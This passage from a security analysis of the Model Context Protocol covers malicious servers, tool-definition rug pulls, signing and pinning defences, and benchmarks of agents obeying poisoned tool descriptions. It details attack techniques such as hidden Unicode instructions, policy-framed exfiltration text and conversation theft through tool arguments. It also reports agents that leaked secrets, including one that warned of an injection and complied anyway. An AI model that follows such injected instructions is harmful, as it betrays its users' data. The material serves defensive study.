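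Koi also concluded that MCP's "entire model" was broken. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, disagreed, arguing that the attacker had used familiar methods against package registries with "a MCP twist". Semgrep is right about postmark-mcp, since the same line of code in an ordinary email library would have stolen the same messages. But its argument does not apply to Deadbugz, which relied on MCP allowing a server to change its definitions at any time and on a model that would read them.

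Researchers can count only the malicious servers they detect, so the number of known cases is a minimum and doesn't show how common such servers are. Most of the known attackers left fixed addresses in code that anyone could download, but a remote server that quietly kept its users' data would leave researchers nothing to examine.

OX Security, another vendor, analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 22% of the MCP servers that the company flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code at installation or import. These percentages cover only flagged servers, so they do not show how likely a server picked from a directory is to be malicious.

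OX also found that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. If that is typical, postmark-mcp is an exception because it started clean, and a check that looks only for later changes would miss most bad servers. The share that were malicious from their first release may be lower, since OX may not have seen every server's first version. The survey also found that 67% of the MCP servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where nobody else can verify the code.

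There is even less evidence about losses. CloudSEK found no organisation that the attackers had compromised through dforge-mcp or the wider campaign. Apiiro's report gives a rare figure for money received, about $49,900 since February 2026 across the 23 wallets linked to the clipboard hijacker. The share that came from people who had installed an MCP server is unknown, because the operation had 36 live GitHub repositories at the time and a payment to a wallet does not show how the sender's computer became infected.

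## What MCP verifies about a tool, and what pinning and signing would add

A client that followed every binding rule in the MCP specification could still have connected a user to any of the malicious servers described so far. Most of the rules cover message formats and whether a user is authorized to use a server, and very few help a client check whether a tool is still the one the user approved.

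The current revision of MCP took effect on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major and twelve minor changes since November 2025. Several tighten authorization, the process by which a client gets permission to use a server on someone's behalf. For example, clients must not send one authorization service's credentials to another. None of the changes requires a client to detect an altered tool definition, verify a publisher's signature or ask the user to approve a tool again.

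### Installing a server

The MCP project runs an official directory, the MCP Registry, which was still in preview in July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the directory stores records about servers, not their code. Each record gives a server's name, its location (such as an npm package or a web address) and instructions for starting it.

Every server name in the registry starts with a GitHub account or a reversed web domain, as in `com.example/server`, and the registry verifies that the publisher controls that account or domain. The person behind postmark-mcp could not have used a name under Postmark's domain, but could have listed a server called postmark-mcp under their own GitHub account. To see that it wasn't Postmark's, a user would have had to notice the account name before the slash.

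Another check links the registry record to the package. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* requires an npm package to repeat the registry name in its metadata file, a Python package to include it in its README, and a container image to have it as a label. This prevents people from listing somebody else's package as their own, but it doesn't verify the code inside.

Only MCPB packages have a mandatory content check. An MCPB package is a file that the developer publishes through GitHub or GitLab, and its registry record must include the file's SHA-256 hash. The registry does not validate the hash, but clients do before they install the file. Under MCP's versioning rules, nobody can edit a published record, so a developer must publish a new version to distribute a different file.

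The other types get weaker protection. The registry rejects version ranges, so a record for an npm or Python package points to one release. A container record can identify an image by its hash, but it can also use a tag such as `1.0.0`, which the publisher can later move to a different image. A remote server's record contains only an address, so the code behind it can change while the record stays the same.

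The registry leaves code scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that copy its records. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware but keep servers with security vulnerabilities. They also treat a server as spam if its description is full of marketing copy and unrelated to its implementation, which is the closest the policy comes to requiring that code match its description. When they delete a server, its record stays available with a changed status, and each marketplace decides whether to drop it.

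Many users never go through the registry, because they install servers directly from npm or GitHub or click a link that sets up the server in their client. For one-click installation of local servers, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* now requires the client to show the full, exact command it will run, warn that the command could be dangerous, and wait for the user's approval. These requirements began as a proposal in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025).

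For an npm package, that command may consist of `npx`, a program that downloads and runs packages, followed by the package's name. The user then sees the command but not the code it runs. If the command doesn't specify a version, it may run different code later. Delimarsky notes that only new installations require consent, so servers already installed keep working as before. The rule also doesn't mention configuration files that arrive inside somebody else's project, which is how the Deadbugz pull requests tried to reach users.

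### Connecting and listing the tools

When a client connects to a remote server over an encrypted web connection, the site's certificate shows that the client has reached the right domain, but nothing shows which program is answering. Under the July revision, servers should identify themselves in every result, but the operator can enter any name or version, and the Model Context Protocol specification tells clients not to rely on the name to distinguish servers.

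The client mostly checks the form of a tool's definition. The input schema must be valid, and clients that use the web transport must also drop a tool if its schema breaks the rules for copying a parameter into a web header. The specification's page on tools doesn't require clients to drop a tool whose description contains instructions to the model.

A definition can also include annotations, which are hints about how the tool behaves. According to a Model Context Protocol blog post (2026), four of them are yes-or-no values, such as whether a tool only reads data or whether it can destroy data. If the developer leaves these out, clients should assume that the tool can modify and destroy data. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted, but the tools page doesn't define how to decide whether a server is trusted. A client that skipped confirmation for "read-only"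 tools would be relying on the server author's claim that they only read data.

One new rule is relevant to rug pulls. Since July, a server's tool list must not vary between connections or change as a side effect of other requests, though it may change over time and depend on the user's permissions. Deadbugz, which appeared two weeks later, broke this rule. Attackers can ignore the rule, but investigators can check for violations by requesting the list over an old connection and a new one with the same permissions. A lasting difference suggests that something is wrong. The specification does not ask clients to run this check.

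### Approving, changing and calling a tool

The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls, but it does not define what an approval covers or when it expires. Many clients tie approval to the tool's name. Rashidi (2026) argues in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* that this is the underlying weakness, because a server can keep the name and change everything else.

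A server that declares its tool list can change should notify subscribed clients when it does. Rashidi points out that the notice is meant to let clients refresh an outdated copy of the list and does not call for new consent. Since July, each list must also state how long the client may reuse it, and the specification's example is five minutes. The server chooses this period, so an attacker who controls the server has some influence over how soon a client collects a new definition.

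The project's security guidance covers subjects such as stolen tokens, malicious web addresses and compromised local servers, but it has no section on tool definitions that change after approval. Its nearest warning is about scopes, the permissions attached to an access token, and lists "silent scope semantic changes without versioning" as a common mistake. The guidance has no equivalent warning about changes to a tool's description.

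When the agent calls a tool, servers must validate inputs and sanitise outputs, and clients should check that structured results match the expected format. These rules help with accidental errors, but they don't show which code produced the result, and a hostile server can return false data in the correct format.

The July revision also lets a server answer a call by requesting more information, for example with a form asking for the user's GitHub username. The user and the client first see the text of this request during the call, so no earlier approval can have covered it.

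### Silent changes and missing isolation

The NSA reached a similar conclusion in May 2026, two months before the revision. It found that even when a client asks for approval, the server's operator can often change what the server does or which data it uses without a new prompt. Many such changes are harmless improvements, and a malicious change looks much the same from outside. A service that the user approved when it was harmless could later reach sensitive resources "without triggering any review".

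The agency's other main finding is that MCP cannot isolate servers from one another well enough to protect private data. Developers may reuse the same server and message structure for different tasks. In the guidance's example, someone repurposes a simple weather server to process information about people or assets at a location. The client may also share information freely among servers that have no direct connection.

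This appears to conflict with MCP's design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation. The principle describes what a well-built host should do, and the NSA complains that the protocol does not enforce it. Even a host that followed the principle would give every server's definitions to the same model, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. The July changes address neither finding.

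Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, place these weaknesses in a wider catalogue of 38 threats. They included only threats with documented evidence that somebody had carried them out, in a laboratory or in real use. Rug pulls are entry MCP-16, in a category for problems of identity, trust and the software supply chain. Shen and colleagues attribute these problems to the lack of any mandatory cryptographic check on a server's identity or content, which leaves clients to trust a web address or a local path.

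They group threats by the remedy each needs. For rug pulls and impersonation, they recommend signed tool lists, packages identified by a hash of their contents, and authentication of both client and server. They put poisoned descriptions in a separate category, for which the remedy is to inspect and filter the text. The separation is sensible because signing a poisoned description doesn't remove the malicious text.

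### Comparing a definition at every listing

A client can detect a changed definition without help from the server. When the user approves a tool, the client converts the definition to a standard form, computes its hash and stores the hash with the server's address and the tool's name. The standard form is necessary because two definitions with the same content but a different field order would otherwise have different hashes.

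The client then repeats the calculation whenever it receives the tool list. If the hash matches, the client passes the definition to the model. If it doesn't, the client should withhold the new text, show the user what has changed and ask for approval again. A warning at the next call would come too late, as the WhatsApp demonstration showed.

The details determine how much protection this gives:

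- The hash has to cover everything the model reads, including parameter descriptions and default values. In Rashidi's experiments, one tool had a harmless main description and a parameter description that asked for the whole conversation.
- A tool the client has never seen has to count as a change. Otherwise an attacker could leave the approved tool alone and add a second one to shadow it.
- The comparison has to happen at every listing. A client that checked only at start-up would have missed Deadbugz if it refreshed the list later in the session.

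The main drawback of pinning is extra prompts. Honest developers also correct and improve their tool descriptions, and a warning for every small edit would add to approval fatigue. A client could reduce this by showing only the words that changed. An organisation could also have one administrator review changes for everybody, perhaps at a gateway, a program that inspects traffic between clients and servers. A draft specification in Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) lists detecting changed schemas as one of a gateway's functions.

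Because it covers only the definition, this check would have missed the line added to postmark-mcp.

### Fixing the version of a package

To control which code a local server runs, the user has to pin its package, most simply by putting an exact version number in the command that starts the server. npm does not allow publishers to reuse a version number, so the same number should always fetch the same release. Recording the package's hash is stronger, because the client can then reject a file with different contents wherever it came from.

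Most packages depend on other packages, and their developers often accept any recent version of those dependencies. Someone who pins only the MCP server could therefore still receive altered code through a dependency. Shen and colleagues put this route in the same category as rug pulls. A lock file addresses it by recording the exact version and hash of every package in the chain.

Pinning delays security fixes as well as attacks. A user who never updates a server will eventually be running one with known vulnerabilities, so somebody has to review new versions before accepting them. Pinning also requires a package to pin, and a remote server has none that the user can see.

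### Signatures and ETDI

A hash comparison works only after the client has seen a tool once. The first time, the client can use a signature to check who published the tool, provided it got the publisher's public key from a reliable source. If an attacker copies the tool and changes its description, the original signature no longer matches, and the attacker cannot create a new one in the publisher's name.

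Bhatt and colleagues build a complete procedure around this, called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI). The publisher signs the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and list of required permissions together. Any change requires a new version with a new signature. When a client receives a definition, it goes through these steps:

1. It verifies the signature and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
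2. It looks for an earlier approval. If there is none, it asks the user.
3. If the version is newer than the approved one, it asks the user again.
4. If the version is the same but the hash has changed, it records possible tampering and asks the user again.
5. If the user agrees, it stores the version, the hash and the permissions.

Step 4 is surprisingly lenient. Under ETDI's rules, a definition may never change without a new version number, so a valid signature on changed content under the same version number means the publisher has broken the rules or lost control of the key. Refusing the tool would be safer than asking a user who probably can't tell which has happened. The procedure also doesn't specify what to do when a server offers an older version than the approved one. An attacker might do this to bring back a version with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid.

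A larger gap is in detecting changes to a server's code, which Bhatt and colleagues identify as the fundamental cause of rug pulls, as in their example of the wallpaper tool. ETDI can include a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests a service accepts and the responses it returns. But the wallpaper tool's provider could add its file search without changing the definition, the contract or the version number, so the client would not detect the change.

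Two other parts of the proposal might limit the damage. Permissions could restrict which accounts the tool can use, and a separate policy engine could decide whether to allow each access to a file or service. The policy engine works only if every access passes through it, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to certify that the software enforces this. Against the wallpaper tool, the policy engine would be the main defence, supported by the signature.

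The paper also notes that developers would have to manage keys, each check would add some delay, and users would face more approval requests. The scheme would be of little use until many publishers and clients adopted it. The proposal includes sample code but no measurements of how well it stops attacks.

The NSA also recommends signatures, but on MCP messages, with expiry times so that an attacker cannot record a message and resend it later. This protects against someone who interferes with messages between client and server, but not against the server's operator.

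### Four cases

| What happened | Binding MCP rules | Definition hash at every listing | Exact package version | ETDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A definition changed after approval, as with the trivia tool and Deadbugz | No check | Detects it | No help if one package contains both texts, or if the server is remote | Asks the user again |
| An update altered a package, as with postmark-mcp | No check | Misses it if the definition is the same | Keeps the old version until the user accepts the new one | Misses it if the definition is the same |
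| Remote code changed behind an unchanged definition | No check | Misses it | Nothing to pin | Misses it unless the API contract also changes |
| The tool was malicious from the start | Only the publisher's name, if the user goes through the registry | Preserves the malicious text | Preserves the malicious code | Shows who signed it |

A tool definition that changes after approval is the easiest case, and a client could handle it today by storing a few hashes of approved definitions. Pinning the package would not be a substitute, because a local server can contain both harmless and harmful descriptions from the start and switch between them without an update.

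Pinning stops a malicious update only for people who already have a clean version. It would probably have kept most users of postmark-mcp on a malicious release. Someone still has to look at the code before pinning it.

Nothing in the table reliably detects changes to the code on a remote server. The NSA's advice to prefer a local server for private data is the most practical answer, because the user can at least inspect and pin a local package. This is possible only if the developer publishes the code.

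No form of comparison can catch a tool that was malicious from the start, because it has no earlier honest version. A signature helps against an impostor if the user knows which publisher to expect, but it does little when the attacker publishes under a new name that nobody has reason to distrust. Most of the malicious servers in OX Security's survey appeared to be of this kind.

### An approval screen that shows less than the model receives

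All of these remedies assume that users can see what they are approving. Rashidi tested this assumption in 2026 with characters that software can read but screens don't display. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes the TAG block, a set of characters intended for labelling the language of a text. Fonts in common applications have no visible shape for these characters, so an attacker can use them to add a complete instruction after an ordinary description, and the user sees only the description.

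Rashidi built a working MCP client and server and tried eight techniques for hiding instructions in descriptions, parameters, tool names, error messages and a definition that changed after approval. For each technique, Rashidi recorded whether the text reached the data that a host would pass to the model, whether it got past a simple keyword filter, whether it was missing from the approval view, and whether the protocol forced a new approval.

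All eight versions arrived, and four got past the filter. Only the one written in invisible characters was also missing from the approval view. The filter raised no alarm on 25 ordinary descriptions that Rashidi wrote for comparison.

Rashidi's finding about the approval view comes from a simulated screen rather than a real client's. The simulation removed invisible characters from the text, so the hidden instruction was bound to disappear. The real evidence is the claim about fonts, which anyone can check on their own client. Rashidi knew of no mainstream client that handles these characters specially, but did not test any.

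Some of the results are also weaker evidence than they appear. Rashidi reports that the protocol did not require a new approval for any of the eight techniques, but only one of them involved a change after approval. The tests gave the same results with three software libraries, which Rashidi presents as evidence that the weakness lies in MCP itself. But two of the libraries come from the same official toolkit, and the third uses that toolkit's message formats. The study also did not test whether any model would read and obey the invisible text.

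Hashes and signatures don't reveal hidden text in a tool definition, because both cover the exact bytes, including any invisible characters. If the user approves a definition with hidden text, the client will store a hash of the full definition and accept it at every later listing. A publisher can also sign such a definition. The fix has to be in how the client displays definitions. It could show a visible marker for each character it can't draw, as web browsers commonly do, or refuse definitions that contain such characters.

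Three other techniques got past the filter but were visible to anyone who read the full definition: the parameter for submitting the whole conversation, a default setting that switched off a sandbox, and a tool with the same name as a trusted one. A client that shows only a tool's name or a short summary would hide the first two from its user, even without special characters.

### Who should do the checking

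The MCP specification leaves approval to hosts, and the official registry leaves code scanning to npm and other package registries and to marketplaces. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the July revision as shifting important security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators. Bhatt and colleagues, like Rashidi, want the protocol itself to change.

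Pinning needs less coordination than signing, because a client receives both the old and new definitions and can compare them on its own. One sentence in the specification could make this check mandatory, and servers would not have to change. Signing requires publishers and clients to agree on a format, and clients also need a reliable source of public keys. The registry might be a good place for those keys, since it already verifies who controls a domain or GitHub account.

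The sharpest disagreement is over how clients launch local servers. The client runs a command from its configuration with the user's privileges. OX Security has complained about this design, and Anthropic replied that the user gives permission.

There is a good case for Anthropic's answer. A local server is a program that something has to start. The protocol cannot detect whether a program is malicious, and a list of permitted commands would achieve little, because ordinary ones such as `npx` can run almost anything. Adding a server is a choice to run software, like installing any other application. The security guidance says that the transport for local servers "is not inherently vulnerable", and it requires clients to show the full command in one-click installations. On this view, a client that hides the command is at fault, not the protocol.

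The first argument for OX's position is that the user's permission offers little protection. The command usually names a package and reveals nothing about its code, so most people have no basis for refusing it. Delimarsky, whose proposal made the consent dialog mandatory, warned that people get used to running commands labelled as MCP servers and may approve a malicious one despite the warning. The guidance recommends a sandbox for local servers but does not require one. Leaving safety to each client also makes many developers solve the same problem separately, while a safer default in the official software kits would reach most of them at once. Those kits have more than 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

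Anthropic's argument is strongest when a user deliberately installs a server and the code stays the same. It is much weaker when the configuration came from someone else, as in the Deadbugz pull requests, or when the package has changed since the user agreed, because the user has not given permission for the program that runs. OX's complaint is also limited, because a safer way of launching servers would not stop a server that starts normally from supplying a poisoned definition.

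Clients could resolve part of the dispute fairly simply. Before asking for approval, a client could find the exact version a command would fetch, compute the package's hash and store both with the user's answer. It could then ask again if either changed. MCPB packages already come with the needed hash, while npm and Python packages would require a little more work from the client.

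## Experiments on whether agents follow poisoned tool definitions

MCP lets a poisoned tool definition reach the model, so theft depends on whether the model follows the hidden instructions. Published success rates range from 0.4% to almost 100%. Much of the variation comes from differences in which models the researchers tested and what they counted as a success.

### MCPTox and the benchmarks that followed

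The first large test appeared in August 2025, four months after Invariant Labs' notification. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built 1,348 test cases around 353 genuine tools from 45 real MCP servers. Each case paired an ordinary user request with an extra tool whose description contained hidden instructions. The researchers put that description in the model's system prompt beside the real tools, sent the request and recorded which tools the model chose to call.

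The researchers counted an attack as successful when the model called one of the legitimate tools to carry out the hidden task. The average success rate across 20 model setups was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. These rates measure the calls that models requested, and the researchers did not check whether any data left the machine.

Their strict criterion also counted an attack as a failure if the agent called the attacker's own tool, because the attack was supposed to work without that call. About 19% of the failures they analysed were of this kind. If the tool's code is also malicious, that call might be all the attacker needs.

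Models rarely refused, and the highest refusal rate, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was below 3%. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the hidden text. Attacks that changed a detail of something the user had asked for, such as an email's recipient, succeeded more often (46.7%) than attacks that added an unrelated action (26.7%). The WhatsApp demonstration used the first kind.

Later teams ran the tools and checked what the agents had done. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 32 cases in a sandbox, then searched the sandbox for evidence such as new files and log entries. GPT-4o carried out the hidden task almost every time, and even the most resistant model did so in 72% of runs. Poisoning the definition of a tool the agent already had succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 82.8% for adding a new poisoned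 tool. This is some evidence that a rug pull helps an attacker beyond letting them reuse the user's earlier approval.

Some of the agents noticed what they had done and tried to reverse it, which Liu and colleagues regard as a promising defence. Reversing an action may restore a deleted file, but an agent can't take back a password it has already sent.

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 2,000 attack instances against ten models and reported an average success rate of 40.35%. The average covers twelve kinds of attack with very different consequences. Hidden instructions in a tool's description succeeded 20.21% of the time. The most successful attack, at 76.5%, used a tool that asked for a parameter it didn't need. In the paper's examples, that parameter is the name of the language model, which isn't secret, but the result still shows how readily models fill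 in whatever fields a schema contains.

The same benchmark addresses a question that Invariant Labs left open, whether it is harder to attack through a tool's reply than through its description. On average, attacks through replies succeeded more often. Replies that posed as a new request from the user succeeded 45.69% of the time. But the pattern differed between models. GPT-5 followed 48.85% of the poisoned descriptions and 0.33% of the replies posing as the user, while GPT-4o-mini followed 2.62% and 91.80%, respectively. GPT-5's result is what one would expect if its developers had trained it to give replies less authority, as Invariant Labs suggested, but had not extended that training to descriptions.

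### The Dynatrace study and its three kinds of evidence

In November 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli of the software monitoring company Dynatrace published the most thorough experiment so far. On three days in July, they tested 18 models in 45 attack scenarios with 12 ways of building an agent, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Eleven of the 12 used agent frameworks, which are software libraries that connect a model to tools, and the twelfth used OpenAI's programming interface directly.

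In each combination, the agent connected to a legitimate MCP server, which offered tools for handling files and making web requests, and a malicious one, which supplied the poisoned text. A shared folder held a file with a planted secret, and a decoy web server stood in for the attacker's and logged whatever it received. The researchers then gave the agent a harmless task and checked the record of its tool calls and the decoy's log.

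They counted an attack as successful if either source showed it, and sorted the successes by strength of evidence:

| What the researchers could confirm | Trials | Share of successes | Share of scored trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decoy received the secret | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| The decoy received a request without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent made a call the attacker wanted, but nothing reached the decoy | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
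| All successes | 2,113 | 100% | 22.9% |

The overall rate of 22.9% is 2,113 successful attacks out of 9,215 scored trials. The full set had 9,720 combinations, but 237 ended in an error and the researchers skipped another 268, mostly because four of the setups could not run GPT-5.5. Dividing by all 9,720 would give 21.7%. The errors have little effect on the rate, which would be 22.4% if they all counted as failed attacks and 24.9% if they all counted as successes.

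Verified theft occurred in about 2.8% of scored trials, or 12.1% of the 22.9% counted in the headline rate. Quoting 22.9% as the rate at which agents gave away secrets therefore overstates the verified figure about eightfold.

However, 2.8% probably underestimates what a real attacker would get. In 1,067 of the trials in the weakest group, the agent put the decoy's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. Those tools recorded the call and returned a canned reply without contacting the decoy, so these trials could not produce the strongest kind of evidence. A real attacker's tool could have kept anything the agent passed to it. In another 290 trials, the agent read the planted file but sent nothing, which is a failure of judgement but not yet a theft. In the remaining 14, it used a tool the scenario had forbidden.

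The measurements look sound. The researchers reviewed 1,259 transcripts by hand, and when they repeated the whole experiment, the overall rate differed by only 0.1 percentage points. The verdict stayed the same in 93.5% of combinations, so most of the successes must have recurred. An attacker who finds wording that works on a particular model can probably reuse it.

The attacks' success rate depended heavily on how the instructions were worded and where they were placed. Plain instructions in a tool's description succeeded 27.2% of the time across 26 scenarios. The rate was 66.0% when the description switched to Chinese or German and presented the theft as a compliance duty. Instructions in a tool's annotations succeeded in 24.3% of trials.

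In Shaikh and Montaruli's 209 trials, text hidden in invisible characters never worked. Rashidi had left open whether a model would obey such text. The result is reassuring, but Rashidi used different invisible characters, from the TAG block, and a model might still read those.

### From 0.4% to 49.7%

The choice of model mattered far more than anything else in the experiment.

| Model | Successful attacks | Scored trials | Rate |
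|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

A low attack success rate can mean that a model resisted the attack or that it was bad at calling tools. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised the attack, since it explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description as its reason. DeepSeek-R1's rate was only 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment, but 70.9% in MCPTox and about 90% in Liu and colleagues' sandbox, so it may have been bad at calling tools in Shaikh and Montaruli's setup. They did not measure how often each model completed its task without an attack, so their data can't distinguish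 between the two explanations.

In 68 of Claude Fable 5's runs, its provider's content filter blocked the request or returned nothing, and the researchers classed these runs as errors. If they had counted them as successful attacks, the attack success rate would have been about 13.5%. That would be unfair because the attacks failed, but the agent did not complete the user's tasks either.

In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 told the user that the text was a prompt injection and then made the call the attacker wanted anyway. A monitoring program that counted each such warning as a blocked attack would have been wrong in those four cases. Models also commonly resist an attack without explicitly refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted in 453 trials but explicitly refused in only 17 of them. It had refused the file theft that Huang and colleagues tried, but in this experiment it gave in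 to 77 other attempts.

In all the earlier benchmarks, researchers concluded that more capable models are easier to attack because they follow instructions more faithfully. Wang, Gao and colleagues found that turning on reasoning mode in Alibaba's Qwen3 raised the average attack success rate by 27.8 percentage points. Liu and colleagues called the pattern a "Paradox of Capability", and Zhang and colleagues described an inverse relation between capability and security.

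The 2026 results no longer support this as a general rule. Anthropic's three newest models were all below 2%, while two from the previous generation were above 12%. Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Large 2 to 43.7% for Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute the differences mainly to how much each company invests in alignment, meaning training a model to behave as intended. That is plausible, but they had no data on what the companies spent or how they trained their models.

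The paper also raises the possibility that a recent model may have met similar examples in training, since all 45 scenarios derive from published techniques. If so, the model's resistance to an unfamiliar attack could be weaker than the table suggests.

### Frameworks that pass the text along

Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of the eleven frameworks and found that every one passed tool descriptions to the model unchecked. None compared a description with an earlier version or limited its length.

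The success rates fit this finding. Eight of the frameworks and the plain OpenAI interface fell between 23.4% and 26.1%, with the plain interface at 25.3%. A statistical test found no sign of a difference among the nine (p = 0.91, meaning that chance alone would usually produce a spread at least this large). The same trials ran on every framework, so they aren't independent observations, and the researchers offer such tests only as a description of the data.

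The other three frameworks differed for mechanical reasons:

- **AG2** had a rate of 4.6%, because the component that carries out its tool calls rarely completed the outgoing request. The model still asked for it.
- **Pydantic AI** had a rate of 16.6%. It refuses to connect two servers that offer a tool with the same name, and 14 scenarios reused a legitimate tool's name.
- **smolagents** had a rate of 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as program code, and the researchers suspect that this sidesteps safety training based on the usual format.

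Pydantic AI's advantage may come partly from the test setup. Five other frameworks would have failed or dropped one of the tools when two tools had the same name. To keep the experiment running, the researchers merged the two tool lists for these frameworks and kept the malicious definition. An attacker who reused a name might have done worse against those frameworks without this change.

Results also varied within models, which the averages don't show. For a typical model, the gap between the best and worst of the nine similar setups was about 10 percentage points, and for Llama 4 Maverick it was 36.5. The choice of framework can therefore substantially affect one model's results even though no framework is safer in general. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study included in the literature review of *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), similarly found that the software around the model explained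 only 0.5% of the variance.

The tests also happened to show that all twelve setups requested the tool list at most once per session. The Deadbugz server switched its definitions after the third tool call, so an agent built on one of these setups would not have fetched the hostile definitions during that session, although nobody designed this as a protection.

### Filtering descriptions before the model reads them

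Shaikh and Montaruli also built a filter that a framework could easily add. When a server connected, the scanner checked each description for unusual length, encoded text and phrases typical of instructions. It flagged 20 of the 45 scenarios and 9 of 125 ordinary descriptions from public MCP servers (7.2%).

The first check caught every scenario that the scanner detected. The check for encoded text looked for the wrong encodings and caught nothing, and the length check caught no scenario that the first had missed. Some of the 25 missed scenarios put their instructions outside the description, where this scanner could not detect them. Others used another language or phrased the instruction as a policy. The scanner therefore missed some of the most successful attacks, including the class with the highest success rate (51.9%), which worked through a tool's parameters.

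Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that named another tool on the same server, for example to recommend it for a different kind of file. Honest developers often write such sentences. Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Log-To-Leak*, had the same problem with a more elaborate detector, which reads a language model's internal activity. It flagged 91 of 100 poisoned descriptions, but also 136 of 159 honest ones. Another detector, DataSentinel, flagged none of the poisoned ones. GPT-4o, when asked to review the descriptions, rejected 11%, and the rest still succeeded 55% of the time.

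Filters that run alongside the model have not done much better. When Liu and colleagues added one to GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 84.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro it rose from 98.0% to 99.8%, which they present as evidence that such filters can backfire. But in a test of 160 runs, a rise of 1.8 points is about three runs and could easily be chance.

Zhang and colleagues tried a classifier trained to recognise risky behaviour in tool use. It reduced the average attack success rate from 40.35% to 28.69%, but the share of user tasks the agents completed also fell, from 56.50% to 48.91%.

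### Five reports, five rejections

Before publishing, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five security reports to four organisations. All five were rejected.

The maintainers of MCP's official software kit replied that hosts should protect against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, which makes the most downloaded of the frameworks, said that its library should pass on information exactly as the server supplied it. LangChain also closed a second report, about a function that skipped the checks on tool inputs, saying the behaviour was intended. Microsoft replied about AutoGen, a separate project from the AG2 framework in the experiment. It pointed out that the attacker must already control the server and that AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. The company deepset, which makes Haystack, also expects users to vet servers as they would any outside service, but agreed to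 clarify its documentation.

According to the researchers, none of those who replied disputed that the attacks work. The disagreement is over who should stop them, and Shaikh and Montaruli call the result an "accountability vacuum". LangChain has a reasonable case against filtering, because a library that dropped every suspicious description would also break legitimate tools, as the false alarms show.

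The objections to comparing each tool description with the approved version are weaker, because the comparison requires no judgement about wording. The software kit's maintainers rejected the report about rug pulls. Reviewing calls instead relies on the user to catch the attack at the worst moment, as Cursor's misleading dialog did in the WhatsApp demonstration. Microsoft's answer assumes that a user who trusts a server on the first day can keep trusting it, and a rug pull exploits that assumption.

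### Theft of the conversation through a tool's arguments

The Dynatrace scenarios mainly targeted files. Two studies from 2026 tested whether a tool's definition can also make the model include the user's conversation in a tool call.

Hu, Fan and colleagues gave the attacker a tool that posed as a logging service. Hidden text in another tool's description led the agent to finish the user's task and then call the fake logging tool. The call passed on the user's request, the name of the last server the agent had used, that server's reply and the agent's own answer. The server's reply is the most worrying item because it could come from a trusted server for PayPal or GitHub, and the attacker would then receive account data without access to the account.

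The researchers tested four models on five servers with 555 requests. In 18 of the 20 pairings of model and server, the agent made the extra call in 62.64% to 100% of trials, and 77% to 96% of the four items it passed on were accurate. GPT-5 scored zero in the other two pairings because it never produced a valid tool call, and it scored 100% with the other three servers. The researchers could identify this cause because they had also measured ordinary task completion. DeepSeek-R1's low score may have the same cause, but that remains unclear.

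The theft rarely affected the user's task, so a user who judged the agent by its answer would usually not have noticed it. In 16 of the 18 pairings, the share of tasks completed changed by less than 7 percentage points.

The attack also worked in single demonstrations in Cursor, running GPT-5.1, and in Claude Desktop, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, but one trial in each is too few to estimate a success rate. The attack depends on the host allowing the extra call. The researchers recommend that clients ask for separate approval before sending one server's data to another, which might stop the attack, but they did not test this.

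*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that steals the conversation through the main tool call, without a second call. The attacker's tool presents itself as the right one for the user's task and has a parameter that seems to need the full conversation, like the "background" field that a messaging tool might include. Jia and colleagues generated the names and descriptions automatically and tested them on simulated users, each with a few legitimate tools and a short invented conversation.

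GPT-5.1 chose the attacker's tool in 71% of trials when the attack targeted the user's request and in 67% when it targeted the earlier conversation. Once it had chosen the tool, it copied the text into the arguments almost word for word, with similarity scores of 0.95 for the request and 0.91 for the conversation, where 1 means identical. The tool never had to open a file, so restricting its disk access would have made no difference. Attackers can tune such descriptions until they contain nothing that looks like an instruction, and the detectors in this study missed nearly all of them.

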